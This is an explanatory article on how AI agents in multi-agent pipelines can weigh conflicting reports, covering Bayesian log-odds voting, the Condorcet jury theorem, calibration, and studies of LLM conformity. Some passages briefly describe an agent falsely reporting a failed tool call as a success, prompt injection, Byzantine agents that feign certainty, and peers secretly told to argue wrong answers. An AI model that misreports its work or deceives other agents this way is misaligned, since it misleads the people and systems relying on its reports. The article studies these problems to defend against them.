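# How AI agents should weigh conflicting reports from other agents

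## Conflicting reports in a pipeline of AI agents

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task, usually with tools such as web search, and sends its output to other agents or to a program. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* defines an agent more briefly as a language model that uses tools in a loop. Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026*, a statement of research priorities by AI safety researchers from many countries, emphasizes that agents plan and act on their own to accomplish complex goals.

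Developers increasingly connect agents in pipelines, where some agents' outputs are other agents' inputs. In Anthropic's research system, for example, a lead agent plans a search, starts subagents that look into different aspects in parallel, and combines their results. A report is an answer or claim that one agent passes to another. It may be a page of prose or a few fields of data. In a fact-checking system in *Conformity Dynamics in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), each report to the central agent contains a verdict of 0 or 1, a probability and a short justification. The receiving agent is the agent or program that must settle on one answer from several reports.

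Reports often conflict, and the receiving agent still has to decide what to accept. If it accepts a false claim, that claim becomes a premise for every agent downstream, as Ghosh notes in *PCM* (2026). How much weight should it give each report when the senders may be unreliable, hostile, or repeating one another?

### A contract and four reports

A receiving agent may have to find out whether a contract allows termination without cause, meaning that a party may end the contract even if the other side has done nothing wrong. Lawyers call this termination for convenience. The wording varies. In *ACORD* (2025), a dataset for contract drafting, one clause lets either party end the agreement for any reason on two weeks' written notice, and another gives the right to Bank of America, the customer, on at least 45 days' notice.

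Checking contracts for such clauses is routine. For *CUAD* (2021), Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues worked with dozens of legal experts to mark the contract passages that a human reviewer needs to see, making over 13,000 annotations. Termination for convenience is one of the categories they marked. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Expert Annotators* (2025) reprints the guideline for it, which describes a right to end the contract unilaterally by giving notice. Commercial agents already do this kind of work. The survey *LLM Agents in Law* (2026) lists Harvey's agent, for contract review and due diligence, and LexisNexis's Protégé, which analyses documents with multiple agents.

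In the example, Agent A answers yes, and Agents B, C and D answer no. On questions of this kind, A's reliability is 85 percent, and each of the others has a reliability of 70 percent. An agent's reliability is the probability that its report on a given kind of question is correct, so we can't infer A's reliability on tax provisions from its 85 percent on termination clauses.

The numbers are illustrative, though not far from what legal agents achieve. *Parthenon Law* (2026) tested three models on Harvey LAB, a benchmark of 1,251 legal tasks. The models met 68 to 83 percent of the grading criteria in an ordinary set-up and 82 to 90 percent with software built for legal work. The comparison is rough because meeting a grading criterion is not quite the same as answering a yes-or-no question correctly.

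Two obvious rules give opposite answers here. Majority vote, which counts each agent equally, gives "no" by three to one, while following the most reliable agent gives "yes."

### Why the agents disagree

Chance alone could produce this split. Anthropic found that its agents behaved differently between runs even with identical prompts. An agent that is right 70 percent of the time may miss a clause in one run and find it in the next, even though the contract is the same.

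The agents may also have read different documents. Suppose the original agreement contains the clause and a later amendment deletes it. If A saw only the agreement and the others saw the amendment, all four may have reported accurately what they read. *Multi-Agent Memory Inconsistency* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studied this situation in due-diligence reviews, where worker agents read documents and report to a lead agent. The researchers planted 73 conflicts across 11 tasks by changing a figure in some documents but not others. When the lead had to rely on workers, the workers together retrieved both versions of the figure in 68.7 percent of cases, but they passed on both in only 35.2 percent of those cases, so the lead often saw only one version. The lead's final reports flagged 13.2 percent of the planted conflicts, compared with 16.2 percent for a single agent that did all the reading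 itself.

The team caught more conflicts than the single agent when one worker read both versions (34.2 percent versus 22.5 percent), but fewer when the two versions went to different workers (10.0 percent versus 18.9 percent). An agent that sees no conflict among the reports it receives therefore cannot conclude that the documents behind them agree.

Sometimes reports conflict because the agents are answering different questions. Another clause in *ACORD* lets the client terminate without cause on thirty days' written notice. If the supplier has no matching right, agents asked whether the contract allows termination without cause can defensibly answer yes or no, because the question doesn't say which party would be terminating. Anthropic had the same problem with short instructions. After a brief request to research the semiconductor shortage, one subagent explored the 2021 car-chip crisis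 while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. Weighting the reports does little to resolve such a conflict, so the receiving agent has to ask a more specific question.

The remaining possibility is deception. In a prompt injection attack, an attacker hides instructions in a web page, an email or a contract, and an agent that reads the text may follow them. Ghosh describes an agent that asks another to refund $120 on an order, claiming that a named person approved refunds up to $200 and that the refund tests passed. The second agent has no other evidence for these claims. Even if it verifies the sender's identity, the claims may be false because an attacker controls the sender or because the sender's model reported a failed tool call as a success.

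### One set of reports, two verdicts

Bayes' rule gives the probability of each answer once the reports are in. In odds form it is

$$\frac{P(\text{yes}\mid\text{reports})}{P(\text{no}\mid\text{reports})}=\frac{P(\text{yes})}{P(\text{no})}\times\frac{P(\text{reports}\mid\text{yes})}{P(\text{reports}\mid\text{no})}.$$

Odds are the probability of one answer divided by the probability of the other. The first factor on the right is the prior odds, which the receiving agent would assign before seeing any report. The second is the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable these reports would be if the true answer were yes with how probable they would be if it were no.

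A answers yes with probability 0.85 if the contract allows termination without cause, and with probability 0.15 if it does not. A's yes therefore multiplies the odds on yes by 0.85/0.15, or about 5.67. B's no multiplies the odds on no by 0.70/0.30, or about 2.33. These ratios are correct if each agent errs equally often whichever answer is true.

Combining the reports also requires an assumption about how the agents' errors are related. Conditional independence means that, once the true answer is fixed, one agent's error doesn't change the probability that another errs. Suppose the true answer is yes. B errs with probability 0.3, and C's probability of erring is 0.3 whether or not B errs. B and C are then both wrong with probability 0.09, and B, C and D are all wrong with probability 0.027.

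The condition that the true answer is fixed matters because accurate agents tend to agree simply by reading the same contract correctly. If yes and no are equally likely beforehand, a no from B raises the chance of a no from C from 50 to 58 percent, even when their errors are independent. *Where Is the Truth When AI Agents Disagree?* (Berti-Equille, 2026) identifies conditional independence as the assumption that lets classical methods treat agreement as evidence of correctness.

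Now let the prior odds be even and let all four agents err independently. The ratios simply multiply. B, C and D together contribute 2.33 cubed, about 12.70, in favour of no, and A contributes 5.67 in favour of yes:

$$\frac{P(\text{no}\mid\text{reports})}{P(\text{yes}\mid\text{reports})}=\frac{12.70}{5.67}\approx 2.24,\qquad P(\text{no}\mid\text{reports})\approx 0.69.$$

Suppose instead that B, C and D are copies of one another, so that whatever one answers the others answer too, while A still errs independently of them. Each copy is right 70 percent of the time, exactly as before. But when B errs, C and D err with certainty, and the probability that all three are wrong is 0.3 where it used to be 0.027. Three identical answers are then no less probable than one. They contribute a single factor of 2.33:

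$$\frac{P(\text{yes}\mid\text{reports})}{P(\text{no}\mid\text{reports})}=\frac{5.67}{2.33}\approx 2.43,\qquad P(\text{yes}\mid\text{reports})\approx 0.71.$$

The two calculations use the same reports and reliabilities. They reach opposite verdicts because they make different assumptions about B, C and D, and these four answers to a single question cannot show which assumption is right.

Agents in a real pool can be full copies of one another. Berti-Equille tested a pool of 13 agents that ran on only five base models (the underlying trained models) and found some exact or near copies among them. Three agents built on one version of the Qwen model had the same accuracy on three of the four test sets. Many real pools presumably lie between copying and independence, with correlated errors, which fall on the same questions more often than conditional independence allows. In the contract example,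 two independent reports at 70 percent contribute a factor of 5.44, just short of A's 5.67, so B, C and D outweigh A only if together they carry at least slightly more evidence than two independent agents would.

The prior odds can also change which answer is more likely. If four in five contracts of this type contained the clause, the receiving agent would start with odds of 4 to 1 in favor of yes, and yes would still have a probability of 0.64 even with three independent noes.

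### Agreement and truth

All four agents could agree on whether the contract allows termination without cause and still be wrong. Checking their answer requires a label, which is the known correct answer to a question, such as a legal expert's annotation of a clause in CUAD. A label-free method doesn't use labels, so it has to rely on the reports and whatever else is known about the agents.

*Verification Pulses and the Cost of Escaping Wrong Consensus* (2026) describes an experiment in which models had to state the value of an operational record, such as the rollout state of a software feature, without access to the record. They had only three earlier reports, which might be stale or wrong. The experimenters had chosen the true value at random, so the models could not work it out from their training. A group of models in that position can agree on an answer, but their agreement adds no information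 about the record.

In other settings, agreement is a good guide. In *Composition, Not Conversation* (2026), eleven models judged whether the final answer in a conversation about images matched a reference answer. Their consensus matched the human verdict on 96.0 percent of 400 conversations, compared with 92.5 percent for the best single judge. The consensus was more reliable when the judges were unanimous, matching the human verdict 99.1 percent of the time, compared with 94.8 percent when they split.

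*Agreement Is Not Validity* (Cohn, Fonteles and colleagues, 2026) reports a much less reassuring result, in which models agreed more with one another than with a human reference. Models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic classified why school pupils had gone wrong in 100 excerpts from mathematics tutoring sessions. The study measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Pairs of models scored between 0.755 and 0.781, but the models scored only between 0.524 and 0.597 against the human reference. The models all tended to diagnose conceptual gaps too readily. The human reference is open to some doubt, since the two raters at first disagreed on 29 of the 100 items, though they settled those without seeing the models' answers.

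The tasks probably account for much of the difference. The eleven judges were given a correct answer and only had to compare against it, whereas Cohn's models had to infer a pupil's reasoning from a transcript. The contract question is somewhere in between, because the answer is in the text but finding it takes interpretation.

Agents can draw the same unsupported connection from the same fragments of evidence but explain it in different words, which makes their explanations look like separate confirmations. In the shared-feed experiment of *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026), acceptance of a rumour stayed above 50 percent both under majority vote and under review by a judge with access to the original material.

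### Known, unknown and hostile sources

The contract calculation assumed the agents' reliabilities were known. An operator can estimate them by running each agent on a few hundred contracts that lawyers have already labelled and counting the correct answers. If the agents' errors are also conditionally independent, a formula gives the best weight for each vote. A would need to be about 93 percent reliable for its yes to outweigh three independent noes.

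Often the agents' reliabilities are unknown because the agents are new or nobody has labels for the kind of question at hand. Someone must then estimate the reliabilities from the reports or set the weights by hand. The shared-memory system in *Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) starts with fixed weights for types of evidence: 0.90 for a database record, 0.75 for a document reference and 0.30 for an agent's bare claim. It ignores agents' self-reported confidence, keeps a separate reliability score for each agent in each domain, and retains both claims when a conflict stays unresolved. The fixed weights rank evidence sensibly, but on their own they could not distinguish A's report from those of B, C and D if all four cited the same contract.

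Hostile agents are even harder to handle. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes faulty agents, which follow the protocol but make mistakes, from adversarial ones, which may act arbitrarily and even send different answers to different recipients. An agent that may send anything, through malfunction or malice, is called Byzantine. The receiving agents cannot tell error from attack, and in the paper's tests the adversarial agent claimed full confidence.

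A good track record does not protect the receiving agent either. D's 70 percent describes its past answers, and an attacker can wait to manipulate D until an important contract comes up. D's "no" would then be worthless as evidence about that contract. If the receiving agent discards it and still treats B and C as independent sources, the odds of "yes" are 5.67 to 5.44, a probability of 0.51.

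## How much a report should count when reliability is known

The contract calculation multiplied the odds by one ratio for each report. Taking logarithms turns that product into a sum, which works as a weighted vote. With two options, an agent of reliability $p$ adds a weight of

$$w=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

to whichever answer it gives, and the receiving agent accepts the answer with the larger total. Agent A, at 85 percent, has a weight of 1.73. B, C and D, at 70 percent, have 0.85 each and 2.54 together, so "no" wins by 0.81, the logarithm of the 2.24 found earlier. If the prior odds are not even, their logarithm joins the sum as one more term. An agent that does no better than a coin toss gets a weight of zero, and the weight of an agent below 50 percent is negative, so that its "yes" counts as evidence for "no."

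No other rule is more accurate as long as the agents' errors are conditionally independent, because the weighted total is then the logarithm of the posterior odds, and the answer with the larger total is the more probable one. Nitzan and Paroush derived the rule for group decisions in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (1982). Shapley and Grofman derived it separately in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies* (1984), then learned that researchers in pattern recognition and automata theory already had it.

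In one example, a group of five has two members who are right 90 percent of the time and three who are right 60 percent of the time. Following one of the best members gives 90.0 percent accuracy, majority vote gives 87.7 percent, and weighted voting gives 92.7 percent. Under weighted voting, the two strong members decide when they agree, and a majority of the other three decides when they don't.

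In the contract pool, using the weights is equivalent to taking a majority vote and letting A break ties. If the four agents err independently, this rule is right 87.9 percent of the time, compared with 85 percent for A alone and 83.1 percent for a majority vote with ties broken at random.

The weight depends only on the agent's own reliability, so an operator can compute it once and use it in any pool. The estimate of reliability can be rough, because many sets of weights produce the same decisions. If B, C and D are each 70 percent reliable, any reliability for A between 70 and about 93 percent gives the same verdict on every combination of reports. This tolerance is useful because Berend and Sapir, in *The range of asymptotic behaviour of the optimality probability of the expert and majority rules*, call full knowledge of the voters' reliability a very restrictive assumption.

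In other pools, a change in one voter's reliability can more easily change which rule is best. For three voters who are right 55, 60 and 70 percent of the time, Shapley and Grofman show that the best rule is to follow the third and ignore the rest. If the first voter improves to 65 percent, simple majority becomes best. Still, picking the wrong one of these two rules lowers accuracy by less than three percentage points in either case.

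### More than two options

Suppose there are $K$ possible answers, and an agent that errs is equally likely to land on any of the $K-1$ wrong ones. Each wrong answer then has probability $(1-p)/(K-1)$. A report in favour of one answer multiplies its odds against any other by $p$ divided by that quantity, which gives the weight

$$w=\ln\frac{(K-1)\,p}{1-p}.$$

*Beyond Majority Voting* (Ai, Pan and colleagues, 2026) calls this rule Optimal Weight and proves that, under conditional independence, it is the most accurate way to combine the answers, weighted or not. The paper also shows that the weighted vote is more accurate than any single agent unless one agent's weight is at least as large as all the other weights combined. In that case combining is pointless, because that agent's answer wins even when all the others agree on a different one.

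Take one agent at 90 percent against three at 60 percent:

| Number of options | Weight of the strong agent | Combined weight of the other three | Reliability needed to override them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.20 | 1.22 | 77.1% |
| 3 | 2.89 | 3.30 | 93.1% |
| 4 | 3.30 | 4.51 | 96.8% |

The strong agent should override the others on a yes-or-no question but defer to them once there are three options. With more options, independent agents that err tend to choose different wrong answers, so three of them rarely agree on the same one.

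This result depends heavily on errors being spread evenly across the wrong options. Ai and colleagues ensure this by shuffling the option labels, which makes "A" and "C" interchangeable on average. But shuffling can't make a tempting wrong answer less tempting. If every agent that errs picks the same wrong option, the question effectively has only two options, and the agent at 90 percent should again override the other three.

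Real questions do contain such traps. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam with four options per question. Ai and colleagues selected 13,886 of its questions on which at least two of four models chose the same wrong answer. Majority vote was right on 17.2 percent of them. Optimal Weight, using reliabilities estimated from the models' answers, was right on 24.8 percent. Selecting questions this way guarantees a low score for any voting rule, so these figures are a poor guide to accuracy on ordinary questions. But they show that better weights recover only a small part of the accuracy lost when models make the same mistakes.

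### The Condorcet jury theorem

Majority vote has its own mathematical defence. The French mathematician Condorcet proved in 1785 that a majority of many independent voters, each right more often than not, is almost certain to be right. For an odd number $N$ of voters with the same reliability $p$, the majority is right with probability

$$P_N=\sum_{h=(N+1)/2}^{N}\binom{N}{h}\,p^h(1-p)^{N-h}.$$

If $p$ is above one half, $P_N$ rises with $N$ and approaches 1. Below one half it falls towards 0.

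| Reliability of each voter | 3 voters | 11 voters | 25 voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 35.2% | 24.7% | 15.4% |
| 60% | 64.8% | 75.3% | 84.6% |
| 70% | 78.4% | 92.2% | 98.3% |
| 80% | 89.6% | 98.8% | over 99.9% |

The theorem's conclusion depends mainly on the voters being numerous, better than chance, and independent. It also assumes two options and even prior odds.

Pipelines seldom have many voters, and small pools gain much less than the theorem's limit suggests. It takes 25 independent agents with 60 percent reliability to match agent A alone. *Thirteen Theorems in Search of the Truth* (Grofman, Owen and Feld, 1983) reports a generalised theorem in which a large group approaches certainty whenever its average reliability stays above one half, even if its members are unequally reliable.

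It is safe to assume that most agents do better than chance on most questions, but the assumption can fail on particular ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives the example of trials with lying witnesses who seem honest. A juror who is usually right may be wrong in most of these trials, and adding more such jurors makes a wrong verdict more likely.

Independence is the assumption most likely to fail. Agents that never communicate can still make the same errors because they saw the same evidence or learned the same way of interpreting it. A mix of easy and hard questions can also correlate their errors. Ai and colleagues describe two agents that are always right on 70 percent of questions and each toss a coin on the other 30 percent, so each is right 85 percent of the time. If their errors were independent, both would be right on 72.3 percent of questions,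 but both are right on 77.5 percent.

One could restore independence by treating easy and hard questions separately, or by separating honest witnesses from dishonest ones. But then the voters must be better than chance on the hard questions too, and they may not be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the fundamental tension between the independence and competence premises, because holding more shared circumstances fixed makes independence more plausible but makes it less plausible that voters are competent in every one of them.

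A little imitation can cancel the whole benefit of having many voters. Grofman and colleagues consider a large group in which everyone, including one opinion leader, is right 60 percent of the time, and each voter copies the leader with probability 0.2. About 68 percent of the votes are right when the leader is right, but only 48 percent are when the leader is wrong. The majority is therefore right exactly when the leader is, 60 percent of the time, no matter how many voters join.

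Dependence can also make weighted voting accept an answer that is certain to be wrong. In one of Shapley and Grofman's examples, an opponent deceives one of three voters, nobody knows which, and the other two are each right 90 percent of the time. A unanimous answer must then be wrong, because the deceived voter supports it, but any system of positive weights would accept it.

The evidence on language models counts more against the independence premise than against the other two. Berti-Equille's pool contained near copies, and the models that Cohn and colleagues tested leaned towards the same wrong diagnosis.

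### When one reliability figure is not enough

Even when errors are independent, a weight is only as accurate as the reliability estimate used to compute it. Suppose an agent is right 90 percent of the time on termination clauses but only 55 percent of the time when it checks whether a fee schedule adds up. If half its past questions were of each kind, its overall record is 72.5 percent, which gives a weight of 0.97. The correct weights are 2.20 for clauses and 0.20 for fee schedules. Using the overall record therefore gives the agent less than half the weight it should have on clauses and nearly five times the weight it should have on fee schedules.

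Some agents err mostly in one direction. Suppose agent A answers "yes" on 98 percent of the contracts that allow termination without cause, but also on 28 percent of those that don't. With equal numbers of each, its overall reliability is 85 percent, which would imply that either answer multiplies the odds in its favor by 5.67. In fact, a "yes" multiplies the odds that the contract allows termination without cause by only 0.98/0.28, or 3.5, while a "no" multiplies the odds that it doesn't by 0.72/0.02, or 36. To weigh such reports properly, the receiving agent needs a confusion matrix, a table that gives the probability of each report for each true answer. For a question with $K$ options, this requires $K(K-1)$ separate numbers per agent instead of one, or 12 for four options.

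Ai and colleagues measured models' bias toward an option's label on a two-option task, predicting which women would drop out of a maternal health programme. GPT-3.5 Turbo chose the option labelled A 76 percent of the time, and a small Qwen model chose it only 21 percent of the time. Stronger models, such as GPT-4o, chose it close to half the time. Shuffling the options deals with this bias because it spreads the errors evenly over the real answers. It doesn't correct an agent that reads termination rights into contracts, because that agent favours "yes" wherever it appears on the list.

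An update to the underlying model can also make an agent's past record misleading. Suppose an agent got 900 of 1,000 labelled questions right, and an update then lowers its reliability to 60 percent. After another 100 questions, its overall accuracy is still 87 percent, which gives a weight of 1.93 instead of the correct 0.41. An operator can avoid this by keeping a separate record for each model version and repeating the labelled test after every update.

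These remedies all divide the labels into smaller groups, which makes the estimates less certain. An agent with 9 correct answers out of 10 has the same observed reliability as one with 90 out of 100. But the lower end of the 95 percent Wilson interval, a standard way to express uncertainty about a proportion, is about 60 percent for the first agent and 83 percent for the second.

### Trust by domain in a shared memory

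*Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* describes a shared-memory system called the Conflict Resolution Tracer (CRT). When two agents write incompatible values to the same entry, CRT scores each claim by averaging three numbers between 0 and 1: how recent the claim is, how strong its evidence is, and how much trust the agent that wrote it has earned in that domain. The claim with the higher score wins, unless the scores differ by less than 0.05, in which case CRT leaves the conflict open.

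Trust is the share of an agent's past claims in a domain that an outside check found correct. Every agent starts at 0.5 in each new domain, so an excellent record in coding doesn't let it overrule a specialist in medicine. If an agent stops making claims, the gap between its trust and 0.5 halves every 30 days. This reduces the influence of old records, but 30 days is slow when the model behind an agent can change in a day.

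The developers compared CRT with a memory that keeps the latest write, using conflicts from social media rumours, answers drawn from web sources, and a synthetic benchmark. Among the cases it decided, CRT was right more often on all three sets, but only the synthetic gain, from 58.8 to 69.2 percent, was statistically significant. The share of decisions that replaced or rejected a correct value also fell, from 12.2 to 3.9 percent on the web answers and from 23.3 to 12.7 percent on the synthetic set.

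However, CRT left many conflicts open. It resolved 58 percent of the synthetic cases and 21 percent of the web cases, compared with 97 and 89 percent for the simpler rule. If open conflicts count as errors, the simpler rule does better on all three sets. CRT therefore suits a memory in which a wrong entry does more harm than a missing one.

Earned trust improved results on the synthetic set. When the developers fixed every agent's trust at 0.5, accuracy on decided cases fell from 69.2 to 63.2 percent, and the share of cases decided fell from 58 to 33 percent. They did not test a version with one overall trust score per agent or one that used stated confidence. The results therefore support keeping a track record, but the case for separating domains and ignoring agents' stated confidence rests on argument alone.

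### Stated confidence

A track record gives an agent's average reliability but doesn't show which of its reports are more likely to be right. The agent's stated confidence in each report could provide that information. If the agent were well calibrated, so that its reports at 80 percent confidence were right 80 percent of the time, the receiving agent could use that confidence in place of $p$ in the log-odds formula.

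Overconfidence badly distorts the result, because the formula's weights climb steeply near certainty. An agent that is right 70 percent of the time but claims 99 percent receives a weight of 4.60 instead of 0.85, enough to outvote five independent agents that honestly report 70 percent. A compromised agent can exploit this by claiming certainty.

Honest agents are overconfident too. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), Kaddour, Patel and colleagues gave three models 100 difficult programming tasks. A second agent on the same base model then inspected each solution and estimated the probability that it was correct.

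| Model | Average stated confidence | Actual success | Chance that a success received higher confidence than a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 73% | 35% | 58% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 51% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 55% |

The last column shows the more serious problem, which is that stated confidence barely separates successes from failures. An operator can correct a uniform exaggeration by checking stated confidence against labelled results and rescaling it. Kaddour and colleagues did this for GPT, and its calibration error, the average gap between confidence and success, fell from 0.42 to 0.01. But when confidence barely separates successes from failures, rescaling gives nearly every report a score close to the agent's average success rate. The operator already has that rate from the track record, so the score adds little information about any one report.

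Agreement about confidence did not help either. When the three models predicted success or failure before starting, they made the same prediction on 87 percent of the tasks, but only 13 percent of those shared predictions were correct.

Later work offers somewhat more support for ranking reports by stated confidence. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) compared three methods of prompting agents for their confidence and found all of them overconfident, but concluded that the scores were still useful for ranking. It suggests that an agent already committed to an action tends to justify it. But when Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) followed four models through tasks of up to 50 steps in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, the agents' confidence did not consistently predict success better than a baseline that used only the step number. Averaging over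 all steps also hid overconfidence that appeared late in a task, which is when an agent usually sends its report.

These were mostly long tasks with many chances to go wrong, and an agent may judge a single contract clause better. Without labelled evidence that it does, the receiving agent should base a report's weight on the reporting agent's track record. Stated confidence can help it decide which reports to check first.

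Some methods produce better confidence estimates. Kaddour and colleagues told the inspecting agent to look for bugs before giving its estimate, which cut calibration error from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. For Claude and Gemini, confidence fell more on failures than on successes, though the sample was too small to be sure of the difference. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) instead trains the agent with rewards for calibration as well as correct answers.

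*Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (King, Fatahi Bayat et al., 2026) uses a separate model to examine the record of what the agent did. The model splits the claim that the agent succeeded into smaller claims, scores each one against the evidence in the record, and multiplies the scores. Five claims at 95 percent each give 77 percent overall, if the claims can fail independently. On three benchmarks, with agents running on GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and MiniMax-M3, this method produced better-calibrated estimates than asking a model directly for its confidence. The best version cost 4 to 7 cents per estimate.

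For the contract, the smaller claims might be that the clause exists, that it covers the party in question, and that no later amendment removes it. The method marks evidence as supporting a claim, undermining it, or leaving it unverified. If A never looked for an amendment, the third claim remains unverified, however certain A sounded.

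## What language-model agents do with conflicting reports

In many pipelines, the receiving agent is a language model that reads the reports in its prompt and writes an answer, and no program computes how much weight each report gets. The weight is implicit in how much a report changes the answer. Researchers measure it by changing one feature of the reports, such as how many agents agree, and asking the same questions again.

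An agent may change its answer after reading other agents' reports for several reasons. It may be updating on evidence, giving more weight to reports from more reliable sources. It may be conforming, adopting an answer because many agents gave it, whether or not they are reliable or independent. Or the argument that came with the answer may have persuaded it. If B, C and D all report "no" with reasons and the receiving agent switches from "yes" to "no," any of these reasons could explain the switch.

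Experiments can separate updating on evidence, conformity and persuasion by changing one thing at a time. To see whether a model updates on evidence, an experimenter can keep the reported answer fixed and change only the source's stated accuracy. To test for conformity, the experimenter can leave out the arguments and make the group as likely to be wrong as right. *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (2026) did this by telling models, for example, that five experts had answered yes. A model that follows such a group is responding to its size or its label. Groups labeled as human experts had more influence than groups labeled as language models, which is a sensible default for a model that has no way to detect that the experts are fictitious. To test for persuasion, the experimenter can keep the number of agents fixed and change only what they write.

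### Stated reliability and track records

Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, stated a source's reliability in the prompt. They took MMLU questions with four options and recorded how often a model picked a particular option unaided. Then they told the model that a predictor with a stated accuracy $r$ had picked that option, and sampled 200 more answers to each question. With four options, a model that weighs the report optimally would shift the log-odds of the reported answer by $\ln(3r/(1-r))$.

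Raising the stated accuracy from 5 to 95 percent should therefore add 5.89 to the weight, which multiplies the odds by 361. It added only 1.46 for Qwen 3.5 2B, multiplying the odds by about 4.3, and 0.40 for Gemma 4 E2B, multiplying them by about 1.5. A predictor that is right 25 percent of the time is only guessing and should have no influence, yet both models moved towards its answer, even when the prompt gave the predictor an accuracy of zero. The models did move away from X when the prompt instead said that a professor thought the answer was *not* X, so they could use an explicit denial but didn't infer one from a source that is always wrong.

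As in the formula, a hint shifted the log-odds by about the same amount on average whether the model had picked the answer 10 or 90 percent of the time beforehand. But the size of the shift depended far too little on the source's reliability. The models were very small, and each prompt contained only one source.

Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, found another departure from Bayes' rule. On arithmetic problems, nine models gave their own initial preferences only 0.20 to 0.65 of the weight the rule requires. Guo and colleagues found little sign of this underweighting, but they sampled answers after the model had reasoned, whereas Kawada and Kellis read the answer's probability directly. Reasoning first may therefore reduce the underweighting.

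Sources can also gain or lose trust through their past answers. *Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (Weng, Chen and Wang, 2025) tested models that answered after six peers had all given the same answer. On questions that GPT-4o got right alone, it switched to a wrong answer 24.4 percent of the time when the peers were wrong and had no history, and 37.9 percent of the time when the same wrong answer came from peers that had been right in earlier rounds. When the peers had been wrong in earlier rounds but were now right, Llama 3.1 405B abandoned its own correct answer on 43.2 percent of questions, even though every peer agreed with it.

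This behavior can be reasonable, since the optimal rule also gives negative weight to a source that does worse than chance. The models' clearer mistake was reacting so strongly to so little history. For Llama 3 70B, the rate was 62.3 percent after one earlier round of wrong answers and only 69.9 percent after five, even though one wrong answer is much weaker evidence of unreliability than five.

### Deferring to a known expert

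*Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (Pappu, El et al., 2026) tested whether teams defer to an expert once they know who it is. Each team of four agents discussed a question for four rounds and then voted. In a survival exercise called Lost at Sea, they had to rank 15 items by usefulness, and only one agent received the US Coast Guard's expert ranking. The teams' error was 55.6 percent higher than the expert's alone when they did not know who the expert was and 58.6 percent higher when they did, so knowing who the expert was did not help.

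The transcripts suggest why. When the expert in a similar exercise refused to move a heating unit up the list, another agent proposed eighth place as a compromise. Compromising like this is close to giving every member the same weight, and teams that did it more did significantly worse on two of the three exercises. It also limited the damage from one agent told to sabotage the ranking. A ranking makes compromise easy, but a yes-or-no question about a contract has no middle position.

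Those exercises used Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini. For standard benchmarks, Pappu and colleagues drew teams from a pool that included GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, and told them which agent had the most expertise on each question. This helped:

| Benchmark | Best single member | Team, expert not named | Team, expert named | At least one member right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro | 86.5% | 86.0% | 86.0% | 91.8% |
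| GPQA Diamond | 78.0% | 76.0% | 83.0% | 88.8% |
| SimpleQA | 52.0% | 51.0% | 60.0% | 62.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 29.0% | 28.0% | 36.0% | 47.5% |
| MATH-500 | 73.5% | 63.0% | 75.0% | 79.0% |

The paper's headline loss of up to 41.1 percent compares the last column with teams that were not told which agent was the expert. Teams that were told beat their best member on four benchmarks and came within half a point on the fifth, though each benchmark had only 100 questions. But the named expert was an agent that had the right answer whenever anyone on the team did, so a program that copied the expert's answer would have matched the last column, which is 11.5 points above the team's score on Humanity's Last Exam.

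### The size of the group

In *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*, Ko, Shin and colleagues (2026) gave a receiving agent the answers and reasons of five peers running on the same model. They secretly instructed some of the peers to argue for a wrong answer. Most models' accuracy held up with one or two such peers but collapsed with three. When all five peers argued for the wrong answer, Gemma 3 12B was right less than 10 percent of the time.

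With three hostile peers, an equal vote among all six agents would be tied if the receiving agent and the two honest peers were right. The collapse therefore suggests that the receiving agent counted its peers and gave little weight to its own answer. The design does not fully separate the effect of numbers from that of persuasion, because each extra peer also brought an extra argument.

In *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026) tested newer models, including GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, using other participants' answers without supporting arguments. Each model filled a blank in a sentence 100 times, for instance with a word for a plain-looking soup that was surprisingly good or bad. It then chose from two candidate words and two fillers, first alone and then after reading that other participants had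 all chosen the candidate it favored less.

When the model had sometimes written that word itself, one participant raised the word's share of the choices by 22 percentage points, and ten raised it by 49. When the model had never written the word but its meaning was close to the favourite's, ten participants raised its share by 30 points. They had no effect when the word's meaning was far from the favourite's. These shifts are not errors, since a sentence can have several acceptable completions, but they indicate that a current model would be likely to accept false reports that are already plausible to it.

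The effect of the number of participants also levelled off, changing by less than 3 points between five and ten. That would be sensible if the extra participants were repeating the others, but ten independent participants would carry twice the weight of five. The models had no way to tell whether the participants were independent.

### Whether the better argument wins

Discussion might correct these mistakes if agents with good arguments persuaded agents with bad ones. In a multi-agent debate, each agent answers, reads the others' answers and reasoning, and answers again. After a few rounds, the group votes. If the arguments help, this final vote should be more accurate than a vote on the initial answers.

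Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) made that comparison in *Debate or Vote*, using groups of five agents on seven benchmarks. With Qwen2.5 7B, a single agent averaged 72.1 percent, the best form of debate 73.8 percent, and an immediate majority vote 76.9 percent. With Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 62.0, 69.9 and 72.4 percent. Voting's lead over debate with Qwen came entirely from the arithmetic benchmark. On the other six, debate and voting both averaged about 73 percent, so debate used more computation without improving the answers.

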